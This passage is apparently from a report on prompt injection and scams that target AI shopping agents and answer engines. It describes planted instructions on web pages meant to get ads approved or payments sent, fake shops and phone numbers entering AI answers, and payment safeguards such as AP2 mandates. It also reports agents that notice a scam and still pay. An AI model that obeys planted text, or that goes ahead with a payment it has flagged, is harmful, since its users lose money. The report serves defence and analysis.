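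This attack can harm shoppers who don't use AI themselves. Platforms increasingly rely on AI to screen adverts because people cannot check them all. If planted text gets one scam advert past the screening, the platform may show it to a great many users, who will reasonably assume that somebody checked it. By contrast, an attack on a personal assistant usually reaches one user at a time.

Unit 42 uses the word "bypass" in a heading about the case, but it knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. Its only evidence is the page. To tell whether the attempt worked, someone would need platform records showing that the AI read the planted text, approved the advert, and would have rejected a copy without it. Outside security companies normally don't have those records, so the lack of a confirmed success is only weak evidence that such attacks fail, although the scammer made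 24 attempts on one page and so probably wasn't confident that any one of them would work.

### Who found the $5,000 payment page?

Four of the twelve cases that Unit 42 describes in detail involve money. Attackers tried to make an agent subscribe its user to a paid plan in one case, make a donation in another, buy running shoes in a third, and, in the fourth, send $5,000 through PayPal to an account the attacker controlled.

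The PayPal page became famous about seven weeks later through another company's report. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026 by searching live sites for four common phrases. Two had a financial aim. One was the same $5,000 PayPal page, and the other tried to steer donations to a payment link. The other eight ranged from an attempt to obtain secret keys to a site owner's request that AI summaries credit him by name and mention cows.

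Sewani considers the $5,000 instruction a weapon ready to use, because it specified the amount, the destination and the steps. Those details show what its writer wanted, or at least what the writer wanted people to think the goal was. But Forcepoint names no agent that followed the instruction and no victim who lost money. Sewani also takes the reuse of wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse, with 54 standard wordings making up 95% of their cases, but saw no evidence of coordination. People copying a well-known joke or a popular anti-crawler notice would produce the same pattern.

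The PayPal case comes from Forcepoint's report, but some outlets credit it to Google, whose post contains no payment cases. Enterprise DNA, for example, presents it as the most striking attack that Google's researchers documented. The mistake probably arose because Google and Forcepoint published in the same week and journalists covered them together. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered both and credited the payment cases to Forcepoint. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covered only Forcepoint's report and named the company as the source of the $5,000 case.

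The error makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Two security companies found the same payment fraud page, and Google reported nothing like it from its much larger scan of billions of pages. A reader who believes Google found such fraud in that scan may conclude that it is widespread. Adding up different companies' cases also exaggerates the evidence, since they often find the same pages.

### How often models obey

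Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to planted instructions taken from real pages. They picked 100 instructions at random, each worded differently, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs: plain text, the page's underlying code, the complete response from the server, and a structured description of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read every output to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of just summarising the page.

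The models followed the planted instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%, and the three smallest models accounted for 50 of these. The often-quoted maximum of 8% applies only to those small models reading plain text. The two commercial models of undisclosed size, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the instructions in 5 of 800 runs.

Across all the models, compliance with planted instructions was 3.9% when the page was supplied as plain text and 1.1% when it was supplied as code. Code can reveal that a passage is invisible to human visitors, which gives the model a reason to disregard it. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue. It may also remove some planted instructions, as it did on Saxton's page. If so, the models followed more than 3.9% of the instructions that reached them as plain text.

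Compliance was low with the longer formats partly because many runs failed. Given the complete server response, models followed the planted instruction in only 0.2% of runs, but 25.8% of runs ended in an error, mainly because the material was too long for the model. Those failed runs are not evidence that the models resisted the attack. The two commercial models pointed out the planted text in a quarter of their runs, but in six runs across the whole experiment a model identified the instruction and still followed it.

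These results could understate or overstate the danger. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the experiment could not show whether they would have sent money or deleted a file. Most of the planted instructions were also crude and unrelated to the task, and a model can easily notice a demand for random numbers in the middle of a product page. An attacker who adapts the text to the agent's task might do much better. But a product may have safeguards that the tested models lacked, and newer models may be harder to fool.

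### Attempts, obedience and losses

A planted instruction causes a loss only if an AI reads and follows it, the surrounding software allows the action, and any person or bank that must approve the action does. Researchers measure different stages of this process, and counts from different stages are not interchangeable.

| What is counted | A published figure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
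| Attempts: pages with planted instructions | 9,676 of 1.2 billion | Whether any AI read them |
| Compliance: test runs in which a model obeyed | 81 of 5,200 | Whether a product in normal use would do the same |
| Losses: money taken from victims | None confirmed by Unit 42 or Forcepoint | How many victims failed to notice or report a loss |

If agents browsed at random, with one affected page in 124,000 and commercial models obeying about once in 160 runs, a model would follow a planted instruction roughly once in every 20 million pages. Most of those instructions would be harmless nonsense. But agents do not browse at random, and attackers seeking money choose where to plant the text.

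*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a July 2026 case in which a live site posing as software documentation tried to make AI agents pay about $3 for a worthless licence. Zscaler linked it to a group of similar sites, including the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had already reported. To test whether agents would comply with such attempts, Zscaler built one with a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 models, four of which made the payment.

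Zscaler's four models in 26 (about 15%) and the 1.6% of runs in the summarising experiment measure different things. Zscaler counted the models fooled by one carefully designed page, while Khodayari and colleagues counted runs with 100 different instructions. Zscaler's page also made the payment look like a necessary step in the user's task. A sensible agent might well buy a cheap licence if the software really required one, so the planted text did not have to divert the model from that task.

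Compliance also depended on what other content the model was given. Zscaler tested the same 26 models on a second site, which impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and contained text urging AI systems to treat it as genuine. None of the models treated the fake site as genuine when they were also given the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 did so in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

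Zscaler did not establish that the attack had caused a loss. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small sum that the page requested. Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier attacks. The site also asked human visitors to pay, so even a payment of the requested amount would not prove that an agent had sent it.

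That distinction was lost in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. The entry states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses and classes the harm as real rather than potential. Zscaler had reported live attempts, but payments only in a sandbox. Anyone who counts incidents from the database will now include this one.

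Real losses could be missing from all of these reports. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the sums between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits that users set for their agents. A person who finds a $3 software licence among a month's purchases may not remember whether the agent needed it, and few people would take the time to find out.

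## How do scams get into AI search answers and shopping advice?

Because a fake shop can mislead an AI without any planted instruction, a filter that looks for such instructions will not catch it.

### From web pages to advice

An answer engine is a search service that replies with text from a language model instead of a ranked list of links. Examples include ChatGPT with web search and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results. If a shopper asks for a handbag by a particular brand, the engine first breaks the question into narrower searches, perhaps for the brand's current range, prices and reviews. It fetches matching pages from the live web or from an index, a stored collection of pages. A ranking program then scores the text and keeps the few passages that seem most relevant. The model condenses those passages into a short reply, usually with links to some of the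 pages.

A fake shop gets into AI answers mainly by being relevant to the shopper's question. A page that lists a brand's bags with prices is an excellent match for a question about buying them, even if the seller has none.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six answer engines with ordinary Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The answer engines showed an average of 4.3 links per reply, compared with 10.3 on the first page of ordinary results. Of the sites in the study, 37% appeared only in the answer engines' replies. Every answer engine except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites than Google did. Most obscure sites are honest, but new copycat shops are obscure too, so this tendency may make them more likely to be cited.

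### What the shopper no longer sees

National Trading Standards, which runs consumer-protection enforcement in England and Wales, lists signs of a fake shop in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. Most of these signs are on the shop's web page, and an AI summary can easily leave them out.

| Sign on the page | What may be left in an AI answer |
|---|---|
| A web address with a misspelling or extra words | A small source label that few people inspect |
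| A price far below what other shops charge | The price, presented as a good deal |
| Bad spelling, poor pictures and an awkward layout | The model's own fluent text |
| No company details or returns policy | Nothing, since summaries rarely mention what a page lacks |

Links to sources are supposed to make up for this, but in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 82% of Grok's replies and 38% of Gemini's had none. Links can also create more trust than the sources justify. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the number and type of citations strongly influenced users even when the citations were wrong.

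Scams can also get in through fake product reviews. According to *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), neither people nor machines can tell AI-written fake reviews from real ones. An assistant that summarizes 500 reviews in one sentence also leaves out other signs of fakery, such as a burst of praise on a single day. The study did not test shopping assistants, though, and a marketplace's own assistant could check reviews against purchase records that outsiders cannot see.

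### The Russell & Bromley copies

Russell & Bromley, a British seller of premium shoes and handbags, went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026. The retailer Next bought the brand, and its separate website closed. Fraudsters then set up copies to catch customers who were still searching for it, according to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*

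In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags and purses. ChatGPT gave products, prices and links to its sources, some of which led to fake shops, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*. TechSpot reports that the shops imitated the real one and offered discounts of up to 80%. Their web addresses combined the brand's name with words like "official" or "London". National Trading Standards lists four fake Russell & Bromley sites and one imitating Dunelm, a home-furnishings chain, and warns that such sites take payment for goods that never arrive.

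Anna Jones of Ask Silver told the *Guardian*, as quoted by Futurism, that scammers seemed to be exploiting the lack of an official site. This is plausible because a brand's own shop is normally the best match for a search on its name, so the copies had much less competition once it was gone. Zscaler's test with the fake DeBank site also supports this explanation, since no model treated the fake as legitimate when it also had the real site.

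BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily a false claim can get into AI answers when nobody else has written about the subject. He published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. But the lack of an official site can't fully explain the fake shops, because Dunelm still had one.

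National Trading Standards blames "poisoning", in which criminals slip documents into the data that developers use to train a model. It cites research showing that a fairly small number of documents can be enough, but gives no evidence that anyone did this here. Ask Silver said only that the model "may" have been poisoned. Ordinary web search is a simpler explanation. The fake shops appeared as linked sources, and OpenAI removed the flagged pages from ChatGPT's index, according to Particle.news' *ChatGPT Returned Links to Convincing Fake Retail Sites*, a machine-written news summary. Removing a page from an index would not repair a poisoned model. If search was the cause, removing pages is a quick remedy, but it only works on pages that somebody has reported. OpenAI also added a form for reporting them.

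The harm is hard to measure. National Trading Standards reports that the sites were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations, but it doesn't explain how they were counted or how many paid. Particle.news mentions one Tom's Guide reporter who lost money after following a link that an AI recommended. RUSI cites a 370% rise in British fraud reports that identify AI as an enabler, but that figure covers every use of AI in fraud, including fake identities and more convincing messages.

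Fake shops also reach people through adverts, without a chatbot. *Beware sneaky copycat shopping websites* (Ramsey, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a fake Marks & Spencer shop spread through an advert. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fake shop posing as the supermarket ALDI that had bought the top advert on a Google results page to offer a television on wheels. Google's AI Overview correctly stated that ALDI did not sell one, so a shopper would have been better off trusting it than clicking the advert.

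### How often are the links bad?

Zhang and colleagues checked every cited site against VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of 97 security vendors, and counted a site as malicious if at least two vendors had flagged it. The share of malicious sites ranged from 0.23% to 0.34% across the six answer engines, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing. On this measure, answer engines are about as safe as ordinary search.

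However, the measure probably misses many fake shops. The queries came mostly from trending topics in the summer of 2025, and entertainment, society and sport made up well over half of them. Vendors also need time to notice a new site, and a copycat shop can take many orders before they do. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google's Safe Browsing, the warning system in many browsers, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took 4.5 days on average to flag them.

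An earlier study sounds much more alarming. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, found that seven AI search products frequently returned malicious links, even for harmless queries. They drew their data from services that track malicious sites, so their test shows what can happen when a search comes close to a known threat. Zhang and colleagues' queries are a better guide to everyday searches.

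In a July 2025 test reported in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands and received 97 different domains, the part of a web address that somebody registers. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated, legitimate businesses. Because Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, these counts don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could land on a site the brand doesn't own.

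None of the 97 was a scam site at the time, but a criminal could register a nonexistent address that the models kept generating. Netcraft describes one real case in which the answer engine Perplexity put a fake Wells Fargo login page above the bank's own site.

### Fake support numbers

A fake phone number is even harder for a customer to spot than a fake link, because it has no odd design or spelling to notice and the person who answers can claim to be anyone. Android Authority reported that an AI Overview gave a business owner, Alex Rivlin, a scammer's number when he was trying to reach the cruise line Royal Caribbean. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described an AI Overview that presented several fraudulent numbers as the airline Emirates' booking lines and included instructions for booking. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records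 financial losses and unauthorised charges among people who called such numbers, though this entry, like the OECD's entry on Zscaler's findings, is AI-generated.

These are individual cases. The closest thing to a rate comes from *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, for which the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions about brands' phone numbers to seven AI systems. The systems supplied a number 91% of the time, and 64% of the numbers matched the brand's customer service pages. Some of the other 36% may be correct despite the title, because many companies have several genuine numbers. Seer gives the example of the hotel group IHG, for which different sources list different numbers that may all reach the company. The post also gives accuracy scores for individual systems, but these range from 68% to 89%, all above the overall 64%, so the figures can't all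 measure the same thing.

Seer also found that when a system cited a page, the support number it gave was on that page 93% of the time. The models were mostly copying, and 59% of the sources they cited belonged to third parties, including complaint sites and directories where outsiders can post. A scammer can therefore get a number into an answer by posting it on one of those pages, without tampering with the company's website or the AI. Systems could block most of this route by taking support numbers only from the company's own site, provided they found the right site.

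### Agents can spot a scam and still pay

Wu and colleagues tested how agents behave once they reach a fraudulent site. They rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. Six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, each attempted 377 tasks. An agent counted as deceived if it took the harmful final step, such as paying. GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived in 11% of its tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%, with the other four models in between.

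When the researchers instead asked the same models whether each site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. In 45% of the failures, the agent had noted a specific risk before it went ahead. One agent questioned a rental deposit to a private individual, which according to the site would not count towards the rent, but paid it anyway. Agents that voiced a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason for proceeding.

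The models went through with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. After the main warning sign appeared, they looked at the site's terms, reviews, contact or "About" page in only 13 of the 492 runs in which they were deceived.

Adding one sentence to the request, warning that some sites might be scams, cut deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested with it, while completion of honest tasks fell by only three points. This suggests that an answer engine could also check whether a shop looks fraudulent before recommending it. Such a check would hurt some honest sellers, because the models, when asked directly, wrongly called up to 9% of the 53 legitimate sites scams, and there are far more honest shops than fake ones.

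Real scams may be harder to recognise than these test sites. On about half of them, the researchers had to add the main warning sign because the original fraud became apparent only after payment. On the other hand, every agent started on a scam site, whereas a decent search system would have filtered out some of those sites.

### Advice that stays biased

A false page normally affects only the answers that draw on it. Some companies have tried to have a more lasting effect by getting into an assistant's memory, the facts and preferences it carries from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found websites with buttons that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking one also prompted the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Unlike a fake shop, this method relies on a hidden instruction, but the assistant receives it as a request from its user.

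Microsoft reviewed AI links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools had made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts, but did not measure how many people clicked or how many later recommendations changed, and it could no longer reproduce some behaviours that others had reported. If an attempt works, the user may get slanted advice for months without connecting it to the button they clicked. Most assistants let users view their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

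### Where promotion becomes manipulation

Marketers use the term "generative engine optimisation" for getting a business into AI answers. Seer sells it as a service, and Aurascape uses the same term for what the phone scammers do. The methods overlap. Zhang and colleagues found that answer engines favour pages that are easier to read and more clearly structured, although the differences were small. Honest and fake shops can both improve their pages in these ways.

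Google's spam policies forbid techniques meant to deceive users or manipulate its systems, and now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in Search. PPC Land (2026) dates that clarification to 15 May 2026 and notes that it applied existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. Under these rules, a company may pay for a link if the page's code marks it as sponsored, but may not secretly buy links to raise its ranking. Using AI to write pages is also allowed, unless the company mass-produces worthless pages to attract search traffic.

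A company that publishes a "ten best" list and puts itself first is an awkward case, because the page may contain nothing hidden or false. Google's marketing account has still told marketing chiefs to stop making "top 10" lists, Southern (2026) reports in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*. Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that Google's John Mueller has warned that its systems will eventually catch such low-effort tactics.

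Marketers have reason to want the rules enforced. Search Engine Journal notes that businesses improving their visibility legitimately now face competitors who may be gaming the recommendations. It also cites research by the company SparkToro, which found that AI brand recommendations vary across nearly every query. A client that sees its name in one answer therefore learns very little about whether its marketing worked.

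Answer engines are partly to blame when self-ranked lists mislead people. Someone who reads the list on the company's own site can see who wrote it and discount it accordingly. If the engine condenses it to "reviewers rank this brand first", the company's self-praise looks like independent advice. Naming the author in the answer ("the company's own list puts it first") would fix that without anyone having to judge the company's motives.

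### Have the spam rules worked?

Google may demote or remove sites that break its spam rules, using automated systems and sometimes human reviewers. Some evidence suggests that brands now gain less from ranking themselves in their own lists. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search consultant Lily Ray found a 38% drop in AI Overviews' citations of such lists. Brands that ranked themselves first were also missing from 83% of the AI answers that used their pages, so a company can evidently supply the source for an answer that recommends its rivals. The spam rules may not have caused the drop in citations, since Google could have changed how it chooses sources for other reasons.

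*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) points to work from Cornell Tech on why manipulation is hard to stop at the source. In November 2026, Google published a document on how it selects the links in its AI answers. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the document as packed with information. It should help honest publishers, but it is also available to dishonest ones.

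Ranking penalties also work best on companies that plan to stay in business. A software firm that drops out of Google's results loses customers for as long as the penalty lasts, but the operator of a copycat shop can abandon the address and register another. Removing such shops quickly therefore matters more than penalizing them severely. Answer engines could act somewhat faster by sharing what they find. Zhang and colleagues found that the malicious sites different engines returned for the same query overlapped heavily, so a fake shop that one company removes from its index may well still appear in another's answers.

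## How does an AI agent pay, and what do the safeguards prove?

After choosing a shop, which may be fake, an AI agent can pay by typing stored card details into the checkout page, handing over a payment token with limits on its use, presenting signed records of what its user authorised, or sending digital money. The method affects how much a deceived agent can spend and what evidence is left if the user later objects to the purchase.

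### Cards, tokens, mandates and stablecoins

An agent can pay without the shop's cooperation by entering a card's number, expiry date and security code on the checkout page, as a person would. The agent, or the software that completes the form for it, therefore holds details that work at almost any online shop. The merchant's fraud filter and the issuing bank check the payment, but they can't tell from the card details whether a person or an agent entered them. The only cap is the card's ordinary spending limit. ChatGPT Wallet uses the same web form but makes it safer with a stand-in card number.

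A payment token refers to a stored card and works only under certain conditions. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token whose conditions can include a single seller, a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The company running the agent stores the card with Stripe and gives the seller the token, which never reveals the card number. The company can cancel the token at any time. A thief who stole the token for a $140 jacket could do very little with it. But the agent sets the maximum to match the order total, so an agent deceived into accepting a $900 total will also set a $900 limit.

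In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a mandate is a signed record of what a user, or an agent within the user's limits, has authorised. The user can limit the merchant, the product, the price and the time. The agent presents mandates to the merchant and to the companies that handle the payment, and they check the signatures and limits before the purchase goes ahead.

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. An agent that pays with stablecoins uses the secret key of a digital wallet to sign a transfer. The computers that keep the shared ledger check that the signature is valid and the wallet contains enough money, but not what the agent is buying. The agent can spend the wallet's whole balance unless the wallet's software enforces a lower limit. There is no chargeback, so a cheated user has to persuade the recipient to return the money.

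### AP2's five roles

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent makes the purchase, the merchant and the bank need other evidence that the user authorised it.

Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from April 2026, added purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body best known for its passwordless sign-in standards. Version 0.2 also replaced "cart" and "intent" mandates with checkout and payment mandates. Older descriptions, such as Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol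 (AP2)*, use the earlier terms.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | Job | Check it must make |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase | None that the others rely on |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms and asks for approval | That the user has given informed consent |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, such as a card token | That the payment mandate is valid |
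| Merchant | Sets the terms of the sale and delivers the goods | That the checkout mandate matches its own offer |
| Merchant's payment processor | Takes the payment | That the token belongs to this purchase |

The trusted surface, which might be a screen in a banking app or a phone's wallet, must not use a language model. The merchant, the credential provider and the processor may use one to communicate, but ordinary code has to make every check in the table. Planted text might make a model treat $900 as less than $200, but it can't change how the code compares the two numbers.

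One company may fill several or all of the five roles. A large platform could supply the agent, the approval screen and the stored card. Its code would still have to run every check, but the user would depend on that one company to run them honestly and correctly.

### One checkout, two mandates

AP2 relies on two standard tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a code computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A hash is a short code computed from a document without a key. In practice, nobody can find two different documents with the same hash.

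The merchant first writes out the checkout, including the items and the total, and signs it. Call this signed checkout C. Its hash is

h = H(C),

where H is normally a standard function called SHA-256. The checkout mandate contains both C and h, and authorises the agent to buy those items. The payment mandate authorises the payment, and contains h as its transaction number, along with the payee, the amount and the card.

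Suppose a user approves a $140 jacket, and the agent then tries to use that payment mandate to buy a $140 gift card from the same shop. The processor must refuse the payment because the gift card's checkout has a different hash from the jacket's.

Splitting the authorisation in two also protects privacy, because the payment companies can do their checks with only the hash, without seeing what the merchant is selling. The payment companies could try to guess the basket by hashing likely ones, but AP2 prevents this by requiring the hashed data to include something unpredictable. Version 0.2 contradicts itself about how to do this. Its main specification accepts only certain kinds of signature, while its security page accepts any kind if the merchant adds enough randomness, as Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* points out.

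Both mandates come in two forms. A closed mandate authorises one exact checkout or payment. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent may later sign a closed mandate itself. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines one limit that lists the allowed merchants and another that lists the acceptable products and their quantities. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the price, payee, card and payment date, and lets a user authorise repeated payments up to a total budget.

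### Buying a jacket with the user present

Suppose the shopper from the earlier example is looking at the phone while the agent buys a $140 jacket. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out roughly these steps:

1. The agent fills a basket at the shop, and the merchant returns a signed checkout for the jacket.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards are available and selects one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
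4. The trusted surface shows the shopper the terms. The shopper approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
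7. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate contains the hash of this checkout, then takes the payment.
8. The processor and the merchant issue signed receipts.

The bank that issued the card still decides whether to approve the payment. It can also ask for more proof, for example by having the shopper confirm in its app.

If the shop raises the price to $160 after step 4, the new checkout no longer matches what the shopper signed, and the purchase fails. The agent also can't change the size, the total or the shop unnoticed. But these checks begin with the basket from step 1, so if a fake review led the agent to the wrong jacket before then, every later check can still succeed.

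### Buying sneakers with the user away

AP2's worked example for an absent user is the purchase of a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9. The open checkout mandate allows one pair of exactly that product from one named shop. The open payment mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to the same shop. The user approves both mandates on the trusted surface and then leaves. Both expire after an hour.

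The agent then finds the sneakers at $199. It gets a signed checkout from the shop and signs the closed mandates with its own key. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the price and the payee. The shop receives both checkout mandates and checks the product and quantity. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's secret key.

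The agent must reveal only the parts of an open mandate that a company needs for its check. For example, if a user allowed five shops, the shop making the sale doesn't need to learn the names of the other four. If the merchant or the credential provider can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final terms.

The sneakers are an easy case because the user wants one exact product. AP2's documentation also gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A payment mandate can enforce the $1,000 limit. Version 0.2 defines two kinds of limit for checkouts, but neither can express "close to the main stage" unless the mandate lists every acceptable seat by its product number. Developers may add new kinds of limit, but each needs a precise rule that ordinary code can apply.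 The agent must also repeat its understanding of the request before the user leaves, which gives the user one chance to correct it.

The specification defines a price cap in whole cents, so $200 becomes 20000, but one of its examples gives a cap of 100.50. If one company's software wrote the cap in cents and another's read it as dollars, a $200 limit would become $20,000.

### How far the limits bound the damage

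AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" given the current state of agent security, so it tells developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice.

AP2's designers accept that planted text may make an agent choose a malicious product or a poor deal, a risk that *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) also describes. They rely on the merchant's signature to protect the terms of the offer and on the user's limits to cap the possible loss. This is sensible, but the size of that loss depends on how strict the limits are. In the sneaker example, a deceived agent can at worst spend $200 on the right shoes from the right shop. With a cap of $1,000 and no list of shops, it could send $1,000 to a copycat shop, because a copycat shop can also sign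 a checkout.

The bound also holds only if the agent uses a single-purchase mandate once. If an agent signed five $199 checkouts under one open mandate and all of them went through, the user would lose $995 despite the $200 cap. AP2 forbids the agent from retrying until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, but this rule offers weak protection if the agent itself may be the attacker. Credential providers, card networks and processors are allowed to reject overlapping mandates, but version 0.2 doesn't require them to. For purchases made while the user is away, I would most want a payment company to confirm that it checks for overlapping mandates and rejects them.

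### How the other protocols differ

OpenAI and Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol for Instant Checkout, OpenAI's first Buy button. The protocol relies on tokens and has no equivalent of AP2's user-signed mandates. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the card details and an allowance to the merchant's payment processor. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI forwards to the merchant to complete the order. The merchant remains responsible for refunds and chargebacks.

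Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* requires every allowance to state a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. It supports only one-time use, so an agent can't reuse a token. The request must also include a fraud warning score, but the only type defined so far is for card testing, in which criminals make small charges to find out which stolen cards work. Processors may also support fewer checks than usual. Worldpay's *ACP delegate token*, for example, limits the method to guest card payments and excludes 3-D Secure, in which the issuing bank asks the cardholder to confirm a payment.

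Google's Universal Commerce Protocol covers more of the shopping process, including the basket and the order, and makes AP2 optional. Mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform declare support for them, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol version of August 2026. Once both have agreed to use mandates, any attempt to complete the checkout without them must fail, which stops an attacker from removing the protection partway through. If either side lacks support, the shop can still accept another form of payment, such as a limited token from Stripe. A shop's support for Google's protocol therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will have a signed record of what the user approved.

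The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025, mainly for small automated payments such as a fee for one page or one batch of data. A server answers the agent's request with the web status code 402, which means "payment required", along with a price and an address for the money. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for the payment, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached. The server, or a payment service acting for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer. In the usual stablecoin version, the signature fixes the amount, the recipient and a time window. It shows that someone with the wallet's key authorised the transfer, but the agent could have done this without the user. Developers can combine x402 with mandates to record the user's limits, and AP2 includes a sample that does this for purchases made while the user is absent.

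Visa and Mastercard also want to help shops tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against the agent's listed public key. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them their own tokens. A shop that recognises an agent can let it through a filter that would otherwise block automated visitors.

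American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes how Stripe obtains such tokens from either network. Stripe's Viraj Gupta says the token is "scoped to the customer's intent" and that the network verifies it when the agent pays. "Intent" can only mean limits that somebody has recorded. Unlike a token under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, this one can work at many sellers, which is convenient but makes the other limits more important. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa also launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, in November 2026.

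The bank deciding whether to approve an agent's payment may see little of what the consumer authorised the agent to do. As of October 2026, merchants, banks and card networks did not routinely exchange this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way to share it. Until that is in use, a bank may have to judge an agent's purchase from much the same data as any other online order.

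The companies are trying to make their systems work together. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) took up AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google to keep a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group that is turning them into a shared standard. Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payment company Ant International on compatible protocols (McConvey, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, since there probably won't be one. So for some time, the evidence behind a purchase will depend on which protocols the shop and the agent share.

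### What the records can settle

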